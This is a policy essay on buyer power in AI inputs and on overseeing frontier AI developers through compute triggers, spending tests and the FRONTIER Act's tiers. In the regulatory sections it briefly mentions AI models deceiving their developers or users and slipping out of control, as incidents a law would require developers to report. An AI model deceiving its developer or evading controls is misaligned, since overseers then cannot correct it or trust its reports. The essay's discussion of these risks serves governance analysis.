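# Buyer concentration in AI chips, data and labor as a lever for oversight

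## What it means for buyers to have market power

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have to buy much of the computing, training data and specialized labor they use, and a few companies do much of this buying. Computing runs on accelerator chips, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running large models, which developers either own or rent by the hour from cloud providers. Training data consists of text, images, code and recordings, some openly available on the web and some available only under license from publishers and other owners. The labor ranges from a small number of highly paid researchers to a much larger number of data workers who write, label and grade the examples that models learn from.

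If a few buyers purchase most of what frontier AI needs, a government could oversee the technology by supervising those buyers. Rules written around today's largest buyers could, however, shield them from later rivals. Both arguments rest on assumptions about how much power large buyers have over their suppliers, and some large buyers have little.

### The single buyer

Economists call a market with one powerful buyer a monopsony, and a market with a few such buyers an oligopsony. The British economist Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony" in print in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). She credited the Cambridge classicist B. L. Hallward with coining it (Thornton 2004, *Retrospectives*).

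In the chapter *Monopsony*, Robinson (1969) started from the principle that a buyer keeps buying until the last unit is worth exactly what it adds to the buyer's costs. She admitted this was a tautology. The added cost equals the price when the buyer is one of many and too small to affect the market. It also equals the price when suppliers can produce any quantity at the same cost, in which case even an enormous buyer has no power over what it pays.

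Buyer power begins when supply is "imperfectly elastic", Robinson's phrase for when a buyer must pay a higher price to get more of something. In *Monopsonistic Exploitation of Labour* (1969), she gave common reasons for this in labor markets. An employer that wants more workers may have to attract them from better-paid occupations, cover the cost of moving from farther away, or overcome a preference for other work.

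Suppose suppliers will provide L units of an input at a price of 10 + 0.5L per unit, so they provide 40 units at a price of 30 and 80 units at a price of 50. Each unit is worth 50 to any buyer, and a buyer pays all its suppliers the same price. When many buyers compete, a rival will outbid anyone paying less than 50, so the price rises to 50 and suppliers provide 80 units.

A single buyer must account for how its own purchases raise the price. Forty units at 30 cost it 1,200. To get a 41st, it must pay 30.50 for every unit, which brings the total to 1,250.50. The extra unit therefore adds 50.50 to the bill, which is its own price of 30.50 plus 20 from paying 0.50 more for each of the other 40. Since the unit is worth only 50, the buyer stops at 40. More generally, the total bill is (10 + 0.5L) × L, and each further unit adds 10 + L to it, an amount that rises twice as fast as the supply price.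 Setting 10 + L equal to 50 gives 40 units at a price of 30.

The overall loss comes from the 40 units that nobody trades. Each was worth 50, and suppliers would have provided them at prices between 30 and 50, so the lost gain is a triangle 40 units wide and 20 high, with an area of 400. Suppliers lose 1,200, because the amount they receive above their minimum price falls from 1,600 to 400. The buyer collects 800 of the 1,200, and the other 400 is the lost gain on the untraded units.

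The gap between value and price depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage change in what suppliers offer a buyer when that buyer's price changes by one percent. One more unit costs the buyer the price plus the raise on everything it already buys, and this sum equals the price multiplied by 1 + 1/(supply elasticity). A buyer that stops where cost meets value therefore ends up at:

(value of the marginal unit) / (price paid) = 1 + 1/(supply elasticity)

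In the example, a one percent rise from 30 is 0.30, which increases supply by 0.6 units, or 1.5 percent of 40. The elasticity is therefore 1.5, which makes the right-hand side 1.67, the same as 50/30.

Writers report this markdown in two ways, which can make the same estimate look larger or smaller. Boal and Ransom, in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, express it as a percentage of the wage paid, so an elasticity of five means a gap of 20 percent. In Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony*, Sydnee Caldwell and Suresh Naidu report how much workers keep of what they produce, which is about 80 percent at an elasticity of four. In the worked example, the gap is 67 percent by the first measure, and suppliers keep 60 percent by the second.

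Because the buyer limits its purchases only to keep the price down, a rule that sets the price can make it buy more. With a legal minimum price of 40, the buyer can no longer save money per unit by buying less, so it buys 60 units instead of 40. Boal and Ransom add the usual warning that setting the minimum too high reduces purchases again. In the example, the buyer would purchase nothing if the minimum were above 50.

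All of this assumes that the buyer posts a single price. If it could bargain with each supplier separately and they split the gain evenly, it would buy all 80 units, at prices from about 30 to 50. Nearly every supplier would still get less than 50, but every worthwhile trade would happen. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, therefore warns against treating a markdown as proof of inefficiency. Large data licenses and senior researchers' contracts probably resemble bargaining more than a posted price.

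AI also has more than one buyer. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu 2026), a review of research on labor markets, gives the standard result for a market with a few buyers, each choosing how much to buy while taking the others' purchases as given. Each buyer faces a supply elasticity equal to the market's elasticity divided by its own share of purchases. With four equal buyers, the example above yields purchases of 64 units at a price of 42. Each buyer holds back less because it pays the higher price on only its own 16 units, rather than on all 64. The welfare loss falls from 400 to 64. Economists have criticized this model for its simplicity, and if the four buyers colluded, they would return to 40 units at a price of 30. Still, going from one buyer to four independent ones removes most of the harm in this example, so a short list of buyers is not enough to infer a large markdown.

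### Who pays for oversight

If a regulator requires record-keeping and inspections that cost the buyer 10 for each unit it buys, a unit that was worth 50 to it is then worth 40.

| Buyers | Before: units and price | After: units and price | Suppliers bear | Buyers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, competing | 80 at 50 | 60 at 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Four, independent | 64 at 42 | 48 at 34 | 8 | 2 |
| One | 40 at 30 | 30 at 25 | 5 | 5 |

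Competing buyers earn no margin on a unit, so they pass the full cost of 10 on to suppliers by paying them that much less. The single buyer, which was earning 20 on each unit, lowers its price by 5 and accepts a margin 5 smaller, because a larger price cut would lose it units still worth buying. The result is the same whichever side is legally required to pay. If suppliers had to pay the 10, the single buyer would offer them 35, again leaving them with 25.

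The same thing happens on the selling side. According to Saylor Academy's *Effect of Taxes*, a competitive industry has to pass a tax on to its customers in full in the long run, while a monopolist may absorb part of it. A firm with market power earns extra profit, which can cover some of a new cost.

The exact split, including the result that suppliers bear the whole cost under competition, depends on the assumption that an extra unit is always worth 50 to buyers. If that value instead starts at 90 and falls by 0.5 with every unit bought, competition again gives 80 units at 50, but suppliers bear only 5 of the cost of 10, and the buyers and their own customers bear the rest. With a single buyer, suppliers bear about 3.3. Suppliers still bear less of the cost when the buyer has power, at least with straight-line curves like these. Applying the table's figures to chips or data would require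 knowing how fast the value of an extra unit falls.

Many oversight costs do not grow with purchases. An annual audit costs roughly the same whether the company bought 30 units or 40, so it doesn't change the single buyer's best quantity or price, and the buyer pays for it entirely out of its 800 in profit. Competing buyers in the example have no profit to pay it from, so some would have to leave the market until those remaining earned enough to cover the fee. A per-unit duty and a flat one of the same total size can therefore fall on different people.

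### Where buyer power comes from

Economists long treated monopsony as a rare case confined to isolated towns. Recent work no longer defines it by the number of buyers. Caldwell and colleagues define an employer's power by the elasticity of the labor supply it faces. They point out that an employer with many competitors may still have considerable power, and that a very large one may have little if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes.

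*Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* (Naidu and Dube, 2024) names three sources of employers' monopsony power. The familiar one is concentration, since a worker who leaves has few places to go when there are few employers. The second is search costs, which give employers power even when there are many of them, because looking for work takes time and people hear about only some of the jobs they could do, often through friends or former colleagues. The third is differences between jobs. Two jobs with the same pay differ in commute, hours, managers and the work itself, and people value those things differently, so an employer that trims wages loses the workers who were nearly indifferent and keeps those who particularly liked working there. Caldwell and colleagues think this third source is probably the largest.

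A review of 73 studies found a median labor supply elasticity of 1.9, which means an employer that used all of its power would pay about 66 percent of what the last worker adds. That figure is uncertain because estimates vary by method. Studies that track a change in wages give about 1.4 on average, while studies that start from a change in demand for the firm's product give estimates above 4. If all employers used their full power, labor's share of national income could be well below its actual level, so something, perhaps fairness norms or the need to keep people working hard, is keeping employers from lowering wages that far.

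A buyer may have much less market power over a few years than over a few months. Boal and Ransom cite an estimate that a hospital cutting nurses' pay by one percent would lose 1.3 percent of its nurses at once and 4 percent within three years.

These findings are about labor, but the same reasoning applies to data and components. The owner of a data archive may know of only a handful of possible licensees. A component designed to one customer's specification has few other buyers, even if many firms buy components. Assessing a buyer's market power in each case requires finding out what the supplier would do if that buyer lowered its offer.

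### Countervailing power

A strong buyer may do some good when the seller is also large, unlike the small, unorganized suppliers discussed so far. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that big retailers and other large customers could win concessions from big manufacturers and so check them. He called this countervailing power. In *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he recalled that textbooks of the time treated it as near-sacred doctrine that competition among many sellers protected consumers from monopoly.

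The American Antitrust Institute's *Buyer Power* (2008) distinguishes classic monopsony from countervailing power. Classic monopsony generally hurts suppliers, consumers and efficiency. Countervailing power held by buyers reduces suppliers' profits and may leave consumers better or worse off. Sellers can also hold countervailing power, as when a union faces a dominant employer.

Galbraith did not really explain why size should win a discount, and later economists found that often it doesn't. In *A Dynamic Theory of Countervailing Power*, Snyder (1996) modeled several sellers who tacitly keep prices high and a buyer who can let orders pile up. A large backlog tempts each seller to undercut the others and win all the orders at once. To prevent this, the sellers have to settle on a lower price. Larger buyers therefore get lower prices, though this mechanism requires more than one seller.

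In other models, a large buyer's advantage depends on the seller's costs. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, a small order covers only the most expensive units, while a large order also includes cheaper ones, so the large buyer can bargain for a lower average price. This advantage disappears when costs are constant. Normann and colleagues (2007) tested this in a bargaining experiment in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*. When the seller's marginal cost was rising, large buyers bid 12 percent less per unit than small ones, and sellers were more willing to accept low bids from them. When marginal cost was constant or falling, large and small buyers bid practically the same.

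Data from the American drug trade similarly suggest that buyers get better prices by being able to switch suppliers, and that buying in volume is a poor substitute. Large drugstores got a modest discount on antibiotics made by competing firms but none on those with a single maker. Hospitals got much better prices than drugstores, apparently because a hospital can restrict which drugs its doctors prescribe and so make manufacturers compete for its business.

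A buyer's market power may help or harm others, depending on how much power the seller has. Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, model one seller and one buyer who bargain over a price per unit. If the seller is too strong, the price is so high that the buyer cuts its purchases, and a stronger buyer would lower the price and raise output. If the buyer is too strong, the price is so low that the seller holds back supply, and a stronger buyer would reduce output further. The two effects cancel at an intermediate balance of power, which depends on how steeply the seller's costs rise and how steeply demand for the final product falls. For coal sold to Texas power plants between 2005 and 2014, they attribute 74.9 percent of the lost output to the mines' power as sellers and 25.1 percent to the plants' power as buyers.

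They also observe that monopsony models of labor usually assume perfectly elastic demand for the final product. The worked example makes the same assumption by holding value constant at 50, which rules out any benefit from a buyer's strength. The example is therefore a fair guide when a powerful buyer faces scattered suppliers, but a poor one when the seller is also powerful. Demirer and Rubens leave out innovation and investment, which in a fast-moving industry could outweigh all the effects they do consider.

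### Few buyers, powerful buyers and chokepoints

People arguing about AI policy often conflate three claims: that an input has few buyers, that those buyers have power over suppliers, and that the buyers form a chokepoint. A chokepoint is a stage that all or nearly all development must pass through, where a regulator can observe it, set conditions or block it. Purchase shares are enough to show that there are few buyers. Showing that they have power over suppliers requires evidence of what suppliers would do if the price fell. Showing that they form a chokepoint requires evidence that developers have no practical way around that stage, and that the regulator has the legal authority and the information to act there.

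Textbooks long used Appalachian coal towns, which had few buyers of labor, as the standard example of monopsony. In the early 1920s, 79 percent of West Virginia's coal miners lived in company housing, often in a town with one employer. But Boal and Ransom report that miners moved readily enough that a one percent wage cut would drive off at least two percent of the workforce within the year and most of it eventually. A company planning ahead would therefore hold wages down by only about 5 percent. Coal also came from many such towns, so an inspector posted in one of them controlled very little of the trade.

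Employers can have market power even where there are many of them. Naidu and Dube estimate that an employer that cut pay by 10 percent would lose perhaps 20 to 30 percent of its workers, even in big cities with many employers. Experimenters have found that workers respond even less to pay changes in online task work, where thousands of employers compete. Employers in both settings have real latitude over pay, but a regulator has no short list of them to supervise, and a firm that disliked the rules in one place could hire in another.

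A chokepoint can exist even when buyers are numerous and have no market power. For example, thousands of small pharmacies might buy a medicine that patients may get only from a licensed pharmacy, each paying whatever the wholesaler asks. Every legal dose still goes through one of them, and the regulator can inspect their records or take away a license. Watching thousands of businesses is expensive, and having few buyers would make it cheaper, but oversight is possible either way.

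American baseball once had all three features and then lost one. Until 1976, a "reserve clause" in every contract tied a player to a single team. Estimates collected by Boal and Ransom suggest that players received less than half of what they added to revenue, possibly as little as a seventh. After the clause ended, players with six years' experience could negotiate with other teams, and by 1989 the estimated markdown had fallen close to zero. The number of clubs stayed at about two dozen, and anyone who wanted to play major-league baseball still had to sign with one of them.

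## The case for overseeing AI through its few largest buyers

Supervising frontier AI through its largest buyers requires that there be few of them, and that nobody can build a frontier model without buying on a similar scale. The buyers don't need any power over their suppliers. If both conditions hold, a regulator with a small staff could do the job. It might have ten premises to inspect, compared with thousands for the pharmacy regulator in the earlier example. It would know which companies to watch, and it could compare what each one reports with what suppliers say they sold it.

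Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and that these systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They expect government to lack technical expertise in this field for years, however much money it has, and want it to focus the expertise it can get on frontier companies. Representative Scott Franklin made a similar argument in July 2026, when he defended a federal bill on the ground that it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

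### Why computing comes first

Much of the theory comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Sastry, Heim and colleagues compared computing power with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a training method at almost no cost, often without leaving a trace, whereas chips are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply is concentrated.

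Frontier AI training is detectable mostly at the chip buyers' facilities. A training run needs thousands of chips working together in a building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, and that building belongs to the developer or to the cloud company the developer rents from.

Sellers control access to chips and cloud computing. A chipmaker can decline an order and a cloud company can close an account, but nobody can take back a published algorithm.

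Sellers and buyers both keep records that make computing quantifiable, so a regulator can check the seller's invoices against the buyer's inventory. Concentrated supply, by contrast, concerns only sellers. Few companies design leading AI chips, fewer can manufacture them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

Some arithmetic shows how much a regulator could learn from a count of chips. Several laws draw a line at 10^26 operations, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Training a model to the line would then take:

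10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost around $140 million. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. Newer chips are several times faster, but a developer would still need thousands of them.

A regulator can use the same calculation to decide which buyers it can ignore. A company with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach the threshold. Purchase records therefore let the regulator work out the most a buyer could have trained, and for nearly every buyer of AI chips that maximum is far below the threshold. The records don't show what a large buyer did with its chips. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather, so the regulator has to ask the buyer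 how it used them.

The best reason to supervise buyers, even though the theory's claim about concentration is about sellers, is that buyers know more about how the chips are used. A chipmaker knows how many chips it shipped and to whom, but the developer knows what it is training, how it tests the result and who has access to it. Cloud companies, which buy chips and sell computing, can see the size of a customer's workload but not necessarily its purpose.

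Sastry and colleagues warned that the controls on computing they proposed could invade privacy and concentrate power if badly designed, and they advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. They also expected better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for any given capability, which would make a fixed computing threshold less effective over time.

### From a purchase to an inspection

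Suppose a new lab rents those 32,000 chips for three months. The rental can lead to oversight only if a law first says who has duties. A computing trigger would cover the lab because its planned run crosses 10^26 operations, and a spending trigger would cover it if its budget were large enough. Once covered, the lab registers with the regulator and names its owners.

The cloud provider applies a know-your-customer rule, as a bank does when it opens an account. It verifies who is behind the order and reports the order's size to the regulator. The regulator checks the report against its register and has reason to inquire if an unregistered customer has placed a very large order. Without this check, the regulator depends on each lab to register itself.

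The registered lab then reports on its models and on serious accidents, and an outside auditor with access to its records and staff checks whether the reports are true. If the lab refuses to cooperate, or a model turns out to be too dangerous, the regulator can order the lab to stop and its suppliers to stop serving it. Cutting off supply can stop a rich company that might simply pay a fine, because the company cannot train a model without chips.

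Governments have enacted some of these steps and dropped others.

| Step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing trigger | Enacted in the European Union (at 10^25 operations), California and New York; proposed for the United States as a whole |
| Spending trigger | Proposed federally; New York replaced its version with a revenue test |
| Registration | Enacted in New York; proposed federally |
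| Customer checks by cloud companies | Proposed federally in 2024, for foreign customers; the order behind the AI part withdrawn in 2025 |
| Customer checks by chip sellers | In force for exports |
| Reports of large training runs and computing clusters | Ordered federally in 2023; withdrawn in 2025 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Enacted in California and New York; proposed federally |
| Independent audit | Enacted in Illinois; proposed federally |
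| Refusal of supply | In force for exports to some countries; a worldwide version withdrawn in 2025 |

The United States came closest to combining these steps under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of computing clusters to report any capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model. The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

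Export controls were also expanded and then scaled back. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Older controls still require a license to ship certain chips to China and some other countries, which forces sellers to find out where their chips are going. The government learns a good deal about foreign buyers from these controls, but almost nothing about American labs that rent chips from American cloud companies, which is the usual arrangement for frontier labs.

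### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers have relied on the amount of computing used in training more than on any other trigger, and its weakness showed early. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold.

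Measuring the computing used in training is also harder than the arithmetic above suggests. Developers train models partly on text that other models produced, and a law would have to specify whether the computing used to produce that text counts. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so somebody must decide whether to count the lost work. Two states could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered. A company could also arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

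Ball and Ramakrishnan like regulation of AI's uses even less. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The firm also could not do much about a model that had learned during training to deceive its users.

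Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the AI developer as a company, as governments already do with many banks and insurers. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a finished drug doesn't usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later. Bank supervisors examine the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like the bank. A foreign government might steal a valuable but poorly guarded training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a much weaker model that contained the knowledge to make biological weapons. Rules about each model's properties would not cover any of these risks.

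Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say a legislature could choose another amount or count only computing. Counting all research and development has the advantage of including salaries and data as well as computing, so a developer that saved on chips by hiring more researchers would remain covered. They also expect a trigger of this kind to need less updating, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the companies' models do.

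One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies, each below the threshold. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before, and can look through a sham company to its owners or treat commonly controlled firms as one, as banking and labor law already do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that bad-faith attempts would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. This seems right for established developers, but is less reassuring for a new lab with unfamiliar backers, unless suppliers report its purchases.

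Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the other objection, that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a rule for big spenders would miss many of the people able to do harm. They reply that the most advanced developers would still pose risks and need supervision, but on regulating everyone else they write that "we do not have any very good answer". Their case is therefore strongest for dangers that appear first at the frontier, such as a highly capable system deceiving its developer, and weak for dangers that cheap models can also pose.

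They may disagree with each other about what covered companies should have to do, which is partly why they leave the question open. The requirements could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Whatever the requirements, supervising companies rather than individual models avoids some arguments about definitions. For example, a developer could regularly report any dangerous capabilities it had found in its systems, without anyone having to decide whether the latest update counted as a new model.

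### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, combines a computing trigger with financial ones. Each tier in the bill adds to the duties of the one below. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some drawbacks of model-based rules.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
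|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model it deploys; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A published safety framework; an annual independent audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
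| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

The computing total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its initial training. This answers part of the complaint about o1. The total does not include the computing a model uses while answering questions, and the bill would not cover a company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models if none of them passed the computing threshold.

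Development spending covers money paid or owed for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accounts treat it. That should include chips bought for training, data licenses and researchers' pay, but apparently not chips bought to serve customers. Since companies move chips between training and serving customers, they would have some freedom in how they divided the cost. A cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of chips only to rent them out would have no duties under the bill. The bill covers AI developers that are large buyers, which is a different group from the largest buyers of chips.

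The incidents a developer must report include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows that the danger has materially increased. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires harm to have occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

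The middle tier's auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, while the top tier's licensed assessor must judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. Both have a right to see records and speak to staff, and the company hires them, so the government can supervise with fewer employees of its own. The government licenses the assessors, reads the reports and goes to court when a company breaks the rules. For most duties, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day.

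If the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, whatever the developer's tier. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding.

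Such an order would bind anyone who knowingly joined in the suspended activity. That would probably include a cloud company that kept renting chips to the developer after learning of the order, so the bill provides an indirect way to cut off a developer's access to chips. But it has no know-your-customer rule for chip sellers or cloud companies, so the Secretary could cut off a lab the government knew about but would have no new way to discover one that had kept quiet.

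### A lab with $3 billion and no revenue

A lab could raise money, spend $3 billion on development over three years, and train a model past the bill's threshold, yet stay in the base tier because it had sold nothing. Its spending would be three times the middle tier's requirement, but a lab must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter that tier.

Such a lab would not need a safety framework, an audit or registration. A developer must publish a report only when it deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available for outsiders to use, so a lab that kept its model to itself would not have to publish one. Until it deployed, its main continuing duty would be to report any serious incidents it noticed. If it did deploy, its report would have to describe any assessments of catastrophic risk made under its safety framework, but it would not be required to have a framework.

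State laws would treat this lab much the same way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, but Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature replaced this spending test with California's revenue test in the final version.

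New York thus replaced a measure based on a company's purchases with one based on its revenue. Revenue is easier to verify, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors, but it is a worse guide to who can train a dangerous model.

The table below applies the tests to five invented companies. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, earned its revenue evenly over three calendar years and raised its spending every year.

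| Company | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI development spending | FRONTIER Act | California and New York | Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab without a product | $0 | $3 billion | Base tier | Not large | Covered |
| Lab with early sales | $150 million | $3 billion | Large | Not large | Covered |
| Established developer | $6 billion | $8 billion | Large | Large | Covered |
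| Technology giant | $30 billion | $40 billion | Very large | Large | Covered |
| Retailer with one model | $90 billion | $600 million | Base tier | Large | Not covered |

The federal revenue threshold of $50 million over 36 months averages less than $17 million a year, about one-thirtieth of California's figure, so it would exempt only labs that sell very little, including those that might keep a powerful model for internal research. Requiring either test instead of both would cover the lab without a product, but it would also put the retailer in the middle tier. Dropping the revenue test and keeping the $1 billion spending test would cover the lab and leave the retailer in the base tier. That rule would be more consistent with the policy's premise that large purchases can be used to identify who needs watching.

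Two other provisions could weaken the tiers. The bill adds a company's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates, which should prevent the splitting that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a company might argue that a subsidiary it owned directly didn't count. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the computing and financial thresholds but never lower them. Raising them makes sense as chips get cheaper and ordinary companies reach them. But if better algorithms made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

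### What is binding so far

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to its committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). In August one supporter, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

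Efforts to pass binding safeguards then stalled. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Representative Lori Trahan, who introduced the bill with Obernolte, wrote on December 1 that she was updating it. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes a version that would place independent evaluators inside the largest labs and require reports of near misses. That version would also let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model whose developer had failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

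Democrats will then control both chambers. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects them to pass a stronger bill in the first months of 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The bill would still need President Trump's signature, which Hashim thinks is more likely than before the election but far from certain.

For now, states do most of the binding regulation. Illinois has the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier labs, according to Trahan, and California will soon certify the evaluators who work with them. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. If it passed in its July form, companies would have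 one set of rules, but a lab that wrongly passed the federal tests might no longer face a stricter state test.

The federal government has meanwhile relied on promises. Lau and colleagues report that on September 29 leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to develop new systems more slowly, and OpenAI temporarily stopped training its strongest ones.

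The accord shows how quickly a government can reach agreement when it has to negotiate with only a few companies. But the accord is voluntary, so it covers only the companies that signed it. A new lab that rented 32,000 chips from a cloud company would have no obligations under the accord unless it signed.

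## The case for reducing buyer power instead of relying on it

Opponents of supervising AI through its largest buyers see concentration itself as a problem for governments to fix. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2023) argues that an AI oligopoly raises prices, discourages new products, exposes the economy to the failure of a single supplier, widens inequality and gives a few companies too much political influence. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical models that share weaknesses.

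A government that builds its safety rules around a few companies gains a reason to keep their number small, because it has more companies to inspect when new developers enter the market and fewer when companies merge.

Much of this argument is about power over customers, such as a cloud company's power over the developers who rent from it. It also applies to buyer power because the largest cloud companies are among the largest buyers of chips, and several of them also develop models.

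### Why frontier AI favors a few large companies

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, start from the fact that training a model costs the same however many people use it. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. To recover that sum, a developer with one million customers would need $130 from each, while one with 100 million customers would need $1.30. Serving an extra customer costs comparatively little. The same model can also edit prose, plan holidays and check code, so its developer can spread the training cost over many lines of business.

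Spending on computing for leading systems roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. Suppose all developers together make $60 billion a year in profit from AI before training costs, and each must spend $6 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. The market can then support at most ten developers. If training costs triple every year while profits before training only double, the maximum falls to six after one year, four after two and two after three. If both triple, it stays at ten. Korinek and Vipra do not predict whether these profits or training costs will grow faster.

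Data and labor add to the leaders' advantage. Researchers want to work where chips are plentiful and colleagues are strong, so a newcomer often has to hire from the leaders and pay people extra to move. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms. A lab with better internal models can also use them to build the next generation sooner. The speedup was probably modest in 2024, when AI wrote about a quarter of Google's new code, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

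Some companies have combined several stages of production, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years. Korinek and Vipra worry that an integrated company could deny rivals an input they need. They also acknowledge a benefit, since a merged company adds one markup to the final price where two separate companies would add two.

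The market nevertheless became more competitive while they were revising their paper. Their first draft, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as the single model with a large lead. By November 2024, sixteen labs had surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding. The market was therefore still open to newcomers, at least to those with a great deal of money. A regulator watching large purchases would probably have noticed xAI long before it caught up.

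Korinek and Vipra suggest a remedy for most of these causes. Public datasets, and sometimes compulsory data sharing, would help developers that own no large platform. Common technical standards would help business customers switch models, and compulsory publication of research would help followers catch up. They also favor stronger powers to stop acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a startup's secrets before a court undoes the deal. Even those powers might not cover a reverse acquihire, in which a company takes a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying it. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024, paying a $650 million license fee.

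### The antimonopoly program

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They would regulate the industry partly with rules that legislatures developed for railroads, telephones and electricity. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust lawsuits, which can take years and deal with one company's conduct at a time.

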